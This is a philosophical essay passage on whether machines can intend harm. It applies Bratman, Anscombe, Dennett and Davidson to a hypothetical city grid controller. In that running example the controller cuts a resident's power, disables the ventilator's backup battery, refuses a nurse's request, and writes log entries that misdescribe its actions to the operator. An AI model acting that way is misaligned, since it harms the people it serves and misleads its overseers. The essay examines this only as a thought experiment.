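Halpern, Kleiman-Weiner, Ward and their co-authors all explain intention in terms of what an agent wants and what it believes its acts will cause. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), the philosopher Michael Bratman rejected the reduction of intentions to desires and beliefs, arguing that we are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what we will do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he developed this idea into the planning theory, according to which an intention is a commitment that settles what to do and shapes the agent's later reasoning. If he is right, a machine might pass the causal tests and still have no intentions, because it might not be committed to any plan.

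### Bratman's planning theory

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons to form intentions for the future rather than wait and choose at the time. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so it helps to do some of it early. People also need to coordinate with one another and with their own future actions.

Bratman's example is his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, since he hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport, and he has to fill that gap in time or the plan will fail. Bratman calls this demand means-end coherence. His plans must also be consistent with one another and with his beliefs. He has arranged to see an old friend in the afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine, however convenient it is. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by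 weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six o'clock, he will normally try to take one then.

Intentions also resist reconsideration. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she decided again, she might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans, so it may be reasonable for her to buy the ticket anyway. People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider and instead rely on habits, which Bratman thinks are reasonable if they serve a person's desires well enough in the long run. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an "interim report" on what seems desirable given what one now knows. Bratman thinks the comparison hides the pressure to stick with a decision.

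### The two bombers as planners

In Bratman's version of the case, the terror bomber attacks a school. Bratman accepts the usual judgment that only the terror bomber intends the deaths. As The Information Philosopher's extract shows, he is more interested in the psychology behind this judgment than in whether it matters morally. His account of what intentions do explains the judgment well.

Killing the children is a step in the terror bomber's plan, so he has to work out how to do it, which includes finding out when the school is full. He can't also plan to drop leaflets urging families to leave, because the two plans conflict. If he learns that the children have moved to another building, he has to change his target. The tactical bomber expects the same deaths, but he doesn't have to work out how to cause them. He could drop the leaflets, provided they didn't give away the raid, and if the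 school turned out to be empty he would bomb the depot as planned.

This closely matches Nagel's idea of guidance by harm, in which you twist the child's other arm if twisting the first doesn't hurt. Bratman's theory adds that the intended harm shapes the agent's thinking before the act. A person who plans to hurt someone has to treat the victim's escape as a problem to solve and must reject options, such as warning the victim, that he would otherwise have good reason to take.

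In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci points out that Bratman allows that the two pilots may differ only in the options they face. The tactical bomber might be just as willing to bomb a school if that were his only way to weaken the enemy, and Di Nucci thinks this makes it hard to defend the claim that his raid is permissible. The two grid controllers are such a pair, since they have the same scores and differ only in how the city has wired the alarm. A defender of the means principle can reply that the principle applies to an agent's reasons for what it does here, not to what it would do elsewhere. If so, the same software could breach the principle at one house and respect it at the next.

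Di Nucci also objects that if the two pilots have the same desires and beliefs, it is unclear why their intentions would differ. Suppose both want the same thing and believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, that destroying the munitions would too, and that they can't do one without the other. A planning theorist can answer that the pilots have adopted different plans, and that adopting a plan involves more than having desires and beliefs.

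A score-maximizing controller can't give that answer. Suppose cutting a house's power both frees electricity for the hospital and sets off the alarm, and either would save the five patients. Nothing in the controller's scores or its model of the world makes one of these the route it has chosen. Ward and colleagues' definition implies that it intends the ventilator's failure, because leaving the house connected would also score 5 if the failure were certain. But if the ventilator has a battery, the freed electricity still saves the five and the resident lives too, for a score of 6, so the controller does not disable the battery. The controller therefore counts as intending the harm but is not guided by it. Guidance by harm is the better test here, because a controller that lets the resident live is not treating the harm as something it needs.

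### Architectures that store intentions

Bratman also helped turn his theory into a design for artificial agents. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent that stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately and organizes its intentions into plans. The agent also has a library of recipes for achieving various effects, which it knows but has not adopted.

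One part of the program proposes ways to complete unfinished plans, and another proposes new options when the surroundings change. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest, adding the best to its intentions. The filter has an override, a set of conditions under which the agent will consider a conflicting option anyway. The override has to be sensitive enough to catch changes that matter without making the agent reconsider constantly. Researchers call such designs belief-desire-intention architectures.

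Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990) expresses commitment in formal logic. It treats an intention as a goal that the agent has chosen, together with conditions under which the agent may drop it. A *fanatically* committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a *relativized* commitment may also drop the goal when some other specified condition holds. Cohen and Levesque also adopt Bratman's view that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed and try again if they fail. This is the readiness to adjust that Nagel described.

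Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic state alongside belief and goal, whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined it in terms of the other two. They distinguish three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it no longer believes success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it still has the goal.

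Rao and Georgeff's logic also separates intended effects from expected ones. A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that a filling always brings pain. In most logics of this type, she would have to intend the pain too. Rao and Georgeff represent each attitude as a set of possible futures, and an agent intends whatever happens in every future in her intention set. That set can include a future in which the filling is painless, even if she believes such a future is impossible, so she need not intend the pain.

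The logic separates an intended effect from a side effect only when the agent merely believes the two are linked. An agent in this logic intends everything that follows logically from what it intends, so a controller that treated "the resident dies" as part of the meaning of "the ventilator fails" would intend the death if it intended the failure. This is the closeness problem again, and as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, whether the harm is intended depends on how the agent describes the world. The proof also shows only that an agent can intend the filling without the pain. Whether a particular agent does depends on what is in its store of intentions.

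Suppose the city runs its grid with software like this. In the alarm case, the plan to save the five patients requires the reserve supply, and the program finds that stopping the ventilator would release it. The program adds that step to its store of intentions. If a nurse asks it to approve a battery for the house, the filter rejects the request because it conflicts with the plan. If the house gets a battery anyway, the program looks for a way to disable it. In the rerouting case, the program stores the resident's death only as a belief. The nurse's request passes the filter, and the program has no reason to change its plan if the resident survives.

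For Bratman, a store labelled "intentions" holds intentions only if its contents lead the system to look for means, exclude conflicting options and act when the time comes. The label is not enough, because a programmer could rename the store "wishes" without changing anything the system does, or add a field called "intention" that no other part of the program reads. The software in the alarm case meets Bratman's standard. It is also easier to inspect than a neural network, since investigators could read its intentions directly, whereas Cano Córdoba and colleagues infer intentions from behaviour.

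But Bratman describes intentions by norms as well as by what they regularly do. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, he regards consistency and means-end coherence as requirements of rationality, so people who ignore them reason badly about what to do. A program whose filter lets through two conflicting plans is certainly faulty, but it is less clear whether it is irrational or merely broken, like a jammed lock. Bratman thinks these requirements get their force from how well planning satisfies the agent's rational desires. If a program's "desires" are just entries its engineers typed in, the requirements may serve only the engineers.

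Bratman doesn't assume that the same standards apply to people and to designed planners. He holds that a person's habit of sticking to plans can make it reasonable for her not to reconsider, but he restricts this defence to avoid a kind of rule-worship, in which someone keeps to a plan just because the habit is generally useful. He conjectures that the unrestricted defence may be more suitable for designing a planner with limited resources. So a machine could have states that work much as our intentions do without being answerable to reasons in the way that we are.

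### An optimizer that commits to nothing

Much of Bratman's case for intentions depends on the limits on how much we can calculate. Bratman and colleagues grant that an idealized agent without such limits could perhaps work out, at every instant, which available course of action has the highest expected utility. Real agents can't, because the world changes while they are calculating. But suppose a grid controller could use its scores and an accurate model of the world to recalculate its best action at every step, without storing any decision.

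In the alarm case, this controller would still disable the battery, because its scores favour doing so. If somebody installs a second battery, it disables that too. If the nurse asks for permission to install one, it refuses, because approving would lower its score. The controller works out the same answer each time, and without new information it has no reason to change course. From outside, it therefore looks committed to stopping the ventilator, although it isn't.

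The optimizer differs from a planner when the situation changes. Suppose that, just before the controller cuts the power, an engineer calls to say she can release the reserve supply by hand, which would save all six people. The optimizer drops the alarm plan at once, because saving six people is better than saving five. Rao and Georgeff describe a possible agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so it will not reconsider a means once it has committed to it. Such an agent would still cut the power, and the resident would die needlessly. It would be strange if the constraint against harming people as a means applied to this agent but not to the optimizer, when both would disable the battery and the optimizer is just quicker to stop.

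The means principle doesn't require intentions for the future, which are where Bratman's theory begins. Someone who twists a child's arm on a sudden impulse may have settled nothing in advance, yet he is still using the child as a means. One could fairly object that the optimizer has no intentions for the future, since it only does what currently scores highest and never settles anything. But that doesn't show that it lacks the kind of intention the principle requires.

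Unlimited computing power also wouldn't remove Bratman's other reason for having intentions, the need for coordination. Suppose two equally good power lines run to the hospital, and the controller and a repair crew must both choose the same one. Each one's best choice depends on the other's, so it helps if one of them settles on a line and sticks to it. Even an ideal optimizer might therefore need commitments to work with others, though it doesn't need them to defeat a battery.

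The means principle does not require commitment over time, because the optimizer can choose an act because of the harm and adjust its conduct to secure that harm without being committed to anything. This leaves open whether the aim is the optimizer's own. Committing to an aim, rather than merely ranking it highest, may help make it an agent's own. It can't be enough, though, since belief-desire-intention software commits to its plans but, like the optimizer, got its goals from the city.

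### Written plans, task lists and memory

Language-model agents are very unlike the ideal optimizer. Their written plans, task lists and notes let earlier deliberation shape later conduct, as Bratman thinks intentions do for people.

Suppose a language-model controller in the alarm case writes a list with three tasks: cut the power to the house, confirm that the ventilator has stopped, and check that the reserve supply has reached the hospital. A controller that was only rerouting power would have no reason to include the second task. But the list counts as an intention only if it affects what the controller does. When the controller finds a battery, the unfinished second task should lead it to look for a way to stop the ventilator. When the nurse asks to install one, the list should be part of why the controller refuses. The controller shouldn't rewrite the list whenever a new message arrives,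 but it should abandon the list if it learns that the five patients have moved to another hospital.

An investigator could test this by editing the file. She might delete the second task, or replace the house with a different one, and see whether the controller's behaviour changes to match. If it does, the list plays much of the role of an intention. If the controller still disables the battery after she deletes the task, the list may only have recorded a plan the network was already following, or the controller may work out the plan afresh at each step, like the optimizer. Distinguishing these two possibilities would take experiments on what happens inside the network.

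Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that combining a model, memory, tools and planning is not enough for agency. A language model can reason fluently without keeping any lasting commitments, and a memory can store facts without anything to determine when they matter. Ferreira, who works at the company Wyrde AI and offers a theory without experiments, adds that a standing intention can lie dormant and does not by itself determine when the agent will act on it. A harmful task that the controller writes down and never reads again is therefore a poor candidate for an intention. This doubt is weaker once the controller has read the task and started looking for the battery.

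Another dispute is whether anything written in a file can be the agent's *own* intention, since the file is outside the neural network. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that states outside a person's head can be part of that person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. When Otto looks up the address of a museum, they say, he believed the museum was there even before he checked. If a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, perhaps a task list can hold a controller's intentions. The case for the controller may even be easier to make, because the network operates the grid together with the surrounding program and files, so the task list is inside the agent even though it is outside the network. Belief-desire-intention systems also keep their intentions in an ordinary data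 store.

One could object that the list is more like a reminder. If you find "call the dentist" in your own handwriting, you may still decide not to call. Your response to the note when you read it commits you, if anything does. A language model likewise has to interpret its list each time, and it might ignore or misread it. It might also obey a line that someone else added. If an intruder adds "disable the battery" and the controller complies, it is hard to believe that the controller had intended this all along. Clark and Chalmers considered requiring that Otto had once consciously endorsed what is in his notebook, which would rule out forged entries. A similar requirement for the controller would be that it wrote the task itself, as a result of its own reasoning about how to save the patients.

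Developers can also replace the model with a newer one and keep the files. If the new model reads the list and continues trying to stop the ventilator, the plan has outlasted the network that wrote it. If the agent is the whole system, it has kept its intention, but if the agent is the network, a new agent has taken over another's plan, as a relief pilot might take over a bombing mission. The relief pilot would have no excuse under the means principle, because once he starts looking for the school, killing the children is part of what he is trying to do.

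## Intention as knowing what one is doing and why

A relief pilot who takes over a bombing mission knows that he is about to bomb a school, and why, without reading the flight log or watching his own hands. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) treats this kind of knowledge as part of doing something on purpose. Most philosophers since, including Bratman, have treated an intention as a mental state that directs conduct, whereas Anscombe looked for it in the conduct itself and in what the agent could say if asked about it. Both sides of the debate over whether machines can intend harm can therefore appeal to her.

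### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?' is given application" (quoted in O'Brien, *Actions and questions*). The relevant sense is the one in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

People can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by saying they didn't know they were doing it. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram 2026) gives the example of a cook who chops vegetables on a board that still has soap on it. Asked why he is putting soap in the salad, he will say he didn't know he was, so he isn't doing that intentionally, although he is chopping intentionally. People can also reject the question if they found out what they were doing only by noticing it. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers "Why?" with a cause rather than a reason. Someone who answers "For no particular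 reason" accepts the question, since people sometimes do things on purpose without any further aim.

### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's main example, a man moving his arm up and down is pumping poisoned water into the supply of a house, and so poisoning the people inside, who run the government. If he wants them out of power, he can explain each of these things by the next. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison them. Each explanation redescribes the same conduct in a wider setting and gives an intention with which he does it. Millgram compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls.

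The series has a limit. The man may hope that the next government will create a utopia, but if he has no idea how his pumping could lead there, creating a utopia isn't part of what he is doing. He needs only a working sense of what leads to what. Still, a person can't be going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement, and someone who acts to get a result can't calmly accept that the act won't produce it. A terror bomber who learns that the school is empty can't say that he is still bombing it to kill the children. The battery test checks for the same thing in an agent that can't talk.

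The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the hired man who knows about the poison, but pumps only for his pay, as poisoning the household intentionally. By Anscombe's own criterion, only his pumping is intentional, because "I was only doing my job" gives no reason for poisoning anyone. He is hardly innocent, since he knowingly kills people for his wages, but under this criterion he belongs with the tactical bomber, while the conspirator belongs with the terror bomber.

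### Speeches to oneself

If the man's own account settled the matter, the conspirator could clear himself by announcing that he too was only pumping. In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) wanted to prevent this abuse while keeping the distinction between intended and foreseen effects. Someone who goes to prison for refusing to do wrong does not intend to lose his job, and a doctor who gives a dying patient a painkiller that may kill her does something very different from a doctor who gives it to kill. But Anscombe thought that from the seventeenth century on, philosophers and theologians had treated an intention as a mental act that anyone can produce at will. On that view, you could make any action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to be doing, as a passage in Patheos' *Anscombe on War and Double Effect* puts it.

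She returned to the point in "Action, Intention and Double Effect", which Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, quotes. Someone kills a person who is blocking a way out and claims only to have moved an obstruction. He might as well claim to be moving a knife through a region of space that happens to contain a neck. Circumstances and the chosen means, she wrote, "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". (How much they dictate is the closeness problem.)

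Chappell concludes that intentions are normally public, and that other people may know a man's intention better than he does. For example, a man might tell himself every evening for 25 years that he will only look in at the bar to ask after a friend, and stay until closing time each time.

Suppose the language-model controller in the alarm case writes in its log that it is "reducing non-essential load". It then cuts the power, finds a battery, disables it and checks that the ventilator has stopped. The log entry is true of the power cut, but disabling a battery does not reduce the load on the grid, so the entry cannot explain the later steps. By Anscombe's standard, the entry does not settle the controller's intention, just as the conspirator's speech does not settle his. Similarly, if the rerouting controller wrote "the resident must die" in its log, that would not make the death a means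 if nothing the controller did depended on the death.

### Asking the grid controller why

The score-maximizing controller has no language, so it can neither answer the question "Why?" nor refuse it, but an engineer can answer on its behalf. In the alarm case, the answers lead from the cut to the ventilator's failure, then to the alarm and the reserve supply. In the rerouting case, they lead from the cut to the freed power, then to the hospital. The resident's death isn't among them, just as the poisoning isn't among the hired man's reasons. Anscombe's order therefore separates the two controllers in the same way as the battery test.

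It is less clear that the engineer has given the controller's *reasons*. *Final models* (2023) points out that Anscombe recognized two kinds of answer to "Why?" and thought neither reducible to the other, whereas the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats every such question as one about causes. Philosophers disagree in the same way about ordinary software. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often assess whether an automated decision is justified if its explanation has some kind of intentional structure. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that explanations of a model's outputs reveal the model's reasons. Even if Zerilli is right, a good justification for a decision may have played no part in producing it, and the means principle concerns what the agent acted for.

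The controller's silence does not rule out intention. Anscombe discusses intention in animals, and Chappell quotes a remark by Anscombe's teacher, Wittgenstein, that the natural expression of an intention is a cat stalking a bird. The cat can't tell us why it is crouching, but anyone can see what the crouching is for. A person can also act intentionally without running through the steps in his head. Anscombe thought the purpose of setting out someone's practical reasoning in full is to describe an order in what he does, and that it would be absurd as a report of his thoughts.

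Millgram's reading suggests that this order could not exist if the agent didn't know it at all, because the agent's understanding of how one thing brings about another holds the layers together. A controller that searches through possible futures has a rough equivalent of this understanding, since its model links the ventilator to the alarm and it uses the link to choose, but the model-free controller has none. When it keeps cutting the power to a house with a battery, it is like a man who keeps pumping after somebody has disconnected the pipe in front of him. Its conduct has the right order only for an observer who knows its history.

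### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of its own intentional action "practical knowledge", and illustrated it with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the man's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's, the mistake is in the detective's list. Practical knowledge is like the shopper's list because it sets the standard that the action has to meet. It is also "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe took from Aquinas.

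A language-model controller's task list works like the shopper's list if the controller treats a ventilator that is still running as something to put right. A record it writes after each command is like the detective's record, though it may contain the same words as the task list.

Anscombe also considers a man who directs a project without seeing it, and asks what becomes of his knowledge if nobody carries out his orders. Language-model agents are always in roughly this position, since they act by issuing commands. If the switch jams, the controller's statement "I am cutting the power to the house" is false as a report, but the director's case suggests that the failure was in the performance. A controller with practical knowledge would try the switch again instead of merely correcting its log.

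### Prediction and practical knowledge

A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after the alarm plan has appeared in the text, the command that cuts the power has a probability of 0.9 and a question to the operator 0.1. The model may seem only to be predicting what it will do, as an observer might.

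Anscombe uses "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. Estimates are justified by evidence, while expressions of intention are justified by reasons for acting. A student who says "I'm going to fail the exam" is normally making an estimate, supported by the classes he has missed. If his reason is that he wants to annoy his father, he is expressing an intention. The University of Notre Dame's *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, points out that this contrast depends on a notion of reasons for action that she discusses only later.

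So the fact that a model is a predictor doesn't settle the question. Its probabilities determine what happens next, rather than estimating something that would happen anyway, and in that respect they are unlike the detective's list. But they are not much like the shopper's either, since the program makes no mistake if it draws the less likely fragment. Anscombe's lists suggest a test. Suppose that after pages of preparation for cutting the power, the program happens to draw "leave the house connected". If the model then writes that this was a slip and cuts the power, it is holding its output to a standard. If it carries on as though leaving the house connected had always been the plan, it is adjusting its account to what happened, as the detective does. A correction would still be weak evidence, because the model learned from text in which people correct themselves. In *Why Sampling Is Not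 Choosing*, Keshet (2026) is more sceptical and denies that language models are capable of the self-attributed action he thinks responsibility requires.

An investigator can also ask the model in advance what it would do about a battery. If the model answers from what it has read about similar systems, its answer is an estimate, however accurate. If it works out that the battery would keep the alarm from sounding and says it would disable the battery for that reason, its answer at least has the form of an expression of intention. Similarly, a model that rereads its log after the event and infers why it cut the power knows its reason only in the way the investigator does. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have any better access to their own reasons.

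### Whether intending involves believing

Practical knowledge may be too strict a requirement even for people. Anscombe held that anyone who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it. According to Özaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (2016), the most influential criticism of this view came from Donald Davidson. In his example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He doesn't know whether the tenth is coming through, but if it is, he is making ten copies intentionally. J. Adam Carter also concludes that such knowledge isn't necessary, using a new case that pays more attention to the agent's control. One reply draws on Campbell's *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, which argues that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. If so, the copier's lack of a confident belief doesn't show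 that he lacks practical knowledge.

There is a parallel dispute about intentions for the future. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, describes one camp, including David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, that identifies intentions with beliefs about what one will do, and another, including Bratman and Sarah Paul, that denies that intending entails any such belief. Clark takes a position between them, holding that intending to do something entails believing that you will do it, but that the intention is distinct from the belief, just as a planet must orbit a star but is not itself a star.

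Clark uses Paul's example of Anna, who has decided to end a love affair, to show that the belief isn't enough. Anna sincerely thinks that she will end it, but her passion for the man is so strong that she was never really going to. She lacks any actual tendency to do it. That tendency isn't enough either, since a pot of pasta can be about to boil over without intending to.

Clark doesn't discuss machines, but each half of his account fits a different kind of machine. A language model may say that it will disable the battery and then not do it, like Anna. The model-free controller is going to cut the power in the sense that the pasta is going to boil over. A controller that searches many steps ahead comes closer to having both halves. To calculate what cutting the power is worth, it has to assume that it will disable the battery afterwards, and if it then fails to, its calculation was wrong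 about its own conduct. Clark counts a representation as a belief if its falsity would show the agent to be in error, so the controller's assumption arguably qualifies.

The means principle can't require a belief in success. A terror bomber who thinks he has one chance in ten of hitting the school is still trying to kill the children. But some awareness seems necessary. Clark borrows Setiya's example of a man who has no idea that his humming is driving his wife crazy, and so cannot be driving her crazy intentionally. The same is true of the driver who unknowingly runs over his uncle.

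### Whether reasons matter to the controller

If you keep asking the conspirator "Why?", he eventually has to say what is good about the thing he wants. Anscombe calls this a desirability characterization, and once he has given one, it makes no sense to go on asking what it is for. It doesn't have to be admirable. One of her examples is "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews." The searching controller can't give a desirability characterization. It saves the five patients because that scores 5, and it contains nothing about why a 5 is good. The engineers could explain, but they would be giving their own reasons. A language model would readily say that human life is valuable, but that doesn't settle whether this consideration led it to act or whether it only produced what people usually say at this point.

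Few philosophers have applied Anscombe to language models, and most of their work is about the users. Herzog (2025), in *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, uses the man at the pump to ask what happens when people hand over part of an action to others who don't know its wider descriptions. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, describe a man who can't explain the shading in his own drawing because an AI tool produced it. They also deny that the tool could have reasons. They argue that people learn to give reasons among others who can understand and challenge them, so an AI system's explanations only simulate reason-giving. Their argument relies on the premise that AI lacks consciousness, which they mostly assume.

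The comparison with animals gives an argument that doesn't need this premise. In a master's thesis that draws on the philosopher Michael Thompson, Castañon Schroder argues that a human action is unified by practical knowledge, whereas an animal's action is unified by the animal's form of life. A cat's crouching and creeping make sense as parts of a hunt because cats live by hunting. The grid controller has no life of its own that the survival of five patients could serve. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, likewise conclude that language models are not autonomous agents and that not every output is an action. On this view, the controller may go through all the steps of using the resident as a means, but they count as steps only because of the city's purpose.

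An Anscombean can answer that this looks for intention in the wrong place. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions an extra feature that accompanies it. Millgram explains that if an intention were added from outside, it could attach to any activity under any description, and chopping vegetables could turn out to be part of someone's commute. Bratman can reply that a mental state that directs an action will naturally fit it, and Millgram grants that the argument alone shouldn't have convinced anyone. He finds it stronger as a point about form, on which an action's order can no more lie outside the action than a statue's shape can lie outside the bronze. If that is right, then once a controller cuts the power, disables the battery and confirms that the ventilator has stopped, each step for the sake of the next, there is no further hidden fact to find. Anscombe also thought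 that many of our descriptions of what people do already describe carrying out an intention. "The controller refused the nurse's request" looks like one, though we also say that a cash machine refused a card.

Denying the controller practical knowledge is awkward because it can leave nobody who knows what is being done. Zhang and Varshney accept that a sailor who hauls a rope in a storm without knowing the whole plan still takes part in an intentional action, because the captain knows the plan. In the alarm case, the operator at the top knows only that the system is supposed to keep people alive. The step that uses the resident appears only in the controller's calculations, so if the controller doesn't know what it is doing, no one can explain to her family the plan in which she died without reconstructing it from records.

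But suppose the controller has intentions in the sense that a cat does. A cat kills a bird to eat it, and nobody thinks the cat has violated a constraint against using the bird as a means.

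## Intention as the best interpretation of conduct

We say that a cat wants a bird because this helps us predict what the cat will do. If the bird hops behind a bush, the cat will probably creep round the bush. According to interpretivism, a person, animal or machine intends something if that is the best interpretation of its conduct as a whole, and having an intention involves nothing more. The view's best-known defenders, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, would disagree with each other about the cat and about some machines.

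### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, explains with machines in mind. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to the system. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers or evolution shaped it to do. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given what it can perceive and what it needs, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, we would predict that a thirsty animal that can see a pool will walk toward it, unless it believes a predator is waiting there.

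If this strategy works well enough, Dennett thinks the system really has those beliefs and desires. A believer is "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". But he thinks parsimony requires that we take the intentional stance only if it gives us predictive power that we couldn't feasibly get in another way, and that we attribute no more detailed beliefs and desires than our predictions need. These states don't have to match particular parts of the system. A chess computer may want to get its queen out early even if nothing in its program explicitly includes that policy.

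### Davidson's interpreter

Chalmers (2025) recounts in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson proposed a project of "radical interpretation" in 1973. An interpreter who knows nothing about a stranger's language, beliefs or desires must work them all out from his behaviour. She can't settle them one at a time. When the stranger looks up, shouts a word and runs indoors, the word may mean "rain" if he wants to stay dry, or "dinner" if he is hungry. David Lewis, replying in 1974, gave the interpreter every physical fact about the stranger, including facts about his brain, rather than only his behaviour.

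Davidson's interpreter has to assume that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, since otherwise she couldn't begin to interpret him. Dennett also assumes rationality, but as a strategy that works better with some systems than with others. For Davidson, a creature whose behaviour fits no broadly rational pattern has no thoughts. Davidson also argued, in *Thought and Talk* (1975), that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts. By that standard, neither the cat nor a grid controller without language has intentions. A language-model controller might have them if it really interprets what the nurse tells it.

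Dennett and Davidson also differ over how real mental states such as intentions are. Dennett's "mild realism" holds that the patterns in behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them, but need not correspond to separate inner states. Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical event, and that when a person has several reasons for an act, the one she acted on is the one that caused it. Davidson's causal view suits the means principle, which concerns the reason an agent acted on. But he thought we identify that reason by making sense of the person, not by examining her brain.

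So either philosopher could attribute intentions to an AI system without examining its internal workings. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, add that on this view the system need not be conscious.

### Interpreting the alarm case

Lederman and Mahowald use a falling apple and a person buying coffee to show when one interpretation is better than another. Gravity explains the apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is at least as simple and gives better predictions when circumstances change. But the buyer's desire for coffee is a better explanation of the purchase than the biology of her cells, which would be enormously more complicated and hardly more accurate.

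Suppose investigators have seen the grid controller cut the power to the house once. It may follow a rule of cutting off the house whenever the hospital runs short, or it may have intended the ventilator to fail so that the alarm would sound. Both descriptions fit a single power cut, so by Dennett's principle the plainer one is good enough. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the circumstances change.

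| Circumstances | If it follows the rule | If it means the ventilator to fail |
|---|---|---|
| As before | Cuts the power | Cuts the power |
| The ventilator has a battery | Cuts the power and stops there | Cuts the power and disables the battery |
| The alarm is broken | Cuts the power | Leaves the house connected |
| A freezer in an empty house would set off the same alarm | Cuts the power to the resident's house | Stops the freezer and spares the resident |

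A controller that searches through possible futures behaves as the last column predicts. The intention predicts all of this behaviour at once, whereas the rule would need exceptions for batteries, broken alarms and freezers, and another for each new obstacle. The model-free controller, which was not trained on situations involving batteries, behaves as the middle column predicts. The rule describes this controller better, because the intention would lead us to expect it to respond to the battery, and it doesn't.

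An engineer who predicts the searching controller's action from the fact that it picks the one with the highest score is taking the intentional stance, even if she never mentions intentions. She has to consider the situation as the controller's model represents it and work out which action would serve the score best, so the score takes the place of a desire. She could instead run a copy of the software and read off the answer. Dennett imagined Martians who could similarly predict everything people do from physics alone, and thought they would still miss a real pattern. Someone who only ran the copy wouldn't see that disabling the battery and refusing the nurse's request serve the same purpose.

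Interpretivists need to be careful about how they define desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Applied to a single act, this definition implies that the tactical bomber desires the civilians' deaths, since he believes his bombs will kill them, and that both grid controllers desire the ventilator's failure. It distinguishes the two controllers only if we look at what they would do in many situations, including one where the ventilator has a battery. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, which guarantees one outcome at a time, examines a small part of this pattern of behaviour.

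The principle of parsimony also helps with the closeness problem. If a nurse moved the resident to another ventilator, the controller would still cut the power to the old one to set off the alarm, so we need not say that it wanted the resident dead. If it could set off the alarm with a false signal, it would do that and leave the ventilator running, which suggests that it wants the ventilator to fail only as a means of setting off the alarm. When it has no other way to set off the alarm, the best interpretation is still that it intends the ventilator to fail.

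If the controller is a language model, Davidson's interpreter would also have to interpret its log. Suppose the controller disables the battery and writes that the resident is "safe". It may mean something unusual by "safe", it may believe that the resident has left the house, or it may want to mislead the operator. The interpreter has to choose among these explanations by looking at what else the controller writes and does.

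### What language models do and want

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find strong evidence that the models have internal representations of the world, but leave open whether they have stable dispositions to act. For an interpretivist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A system that doesn't really act therefore has neither.

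Goldstein and Levinstein don't think that producing only text is a serious obstacle, since a person could live entirely through text and still want things. They cite experiments in which two versions of ChatGPT played games about dividing money. After playing the responder, who accepts or rejects an offer, the older version made more generous offers as proposer. The newer version didn't change its offers, but after playing the proposer, it asked for less as responder. More striking evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try again when something fails.

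Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate about these agents because users set their goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may produce a patchwork of tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. User-set goals matter less for the means principle than they might seem to. If an operator types "keep as many people alive as possible" and the controller works out that it needs a ventilator to stop, the operator supplied the end but not the means. The patchwork is a more serious problem. If the controller disables the battery under one wording of the instruction but not under another with the same meaning, we can predict very little from saying that it meant the ventilator to fail.

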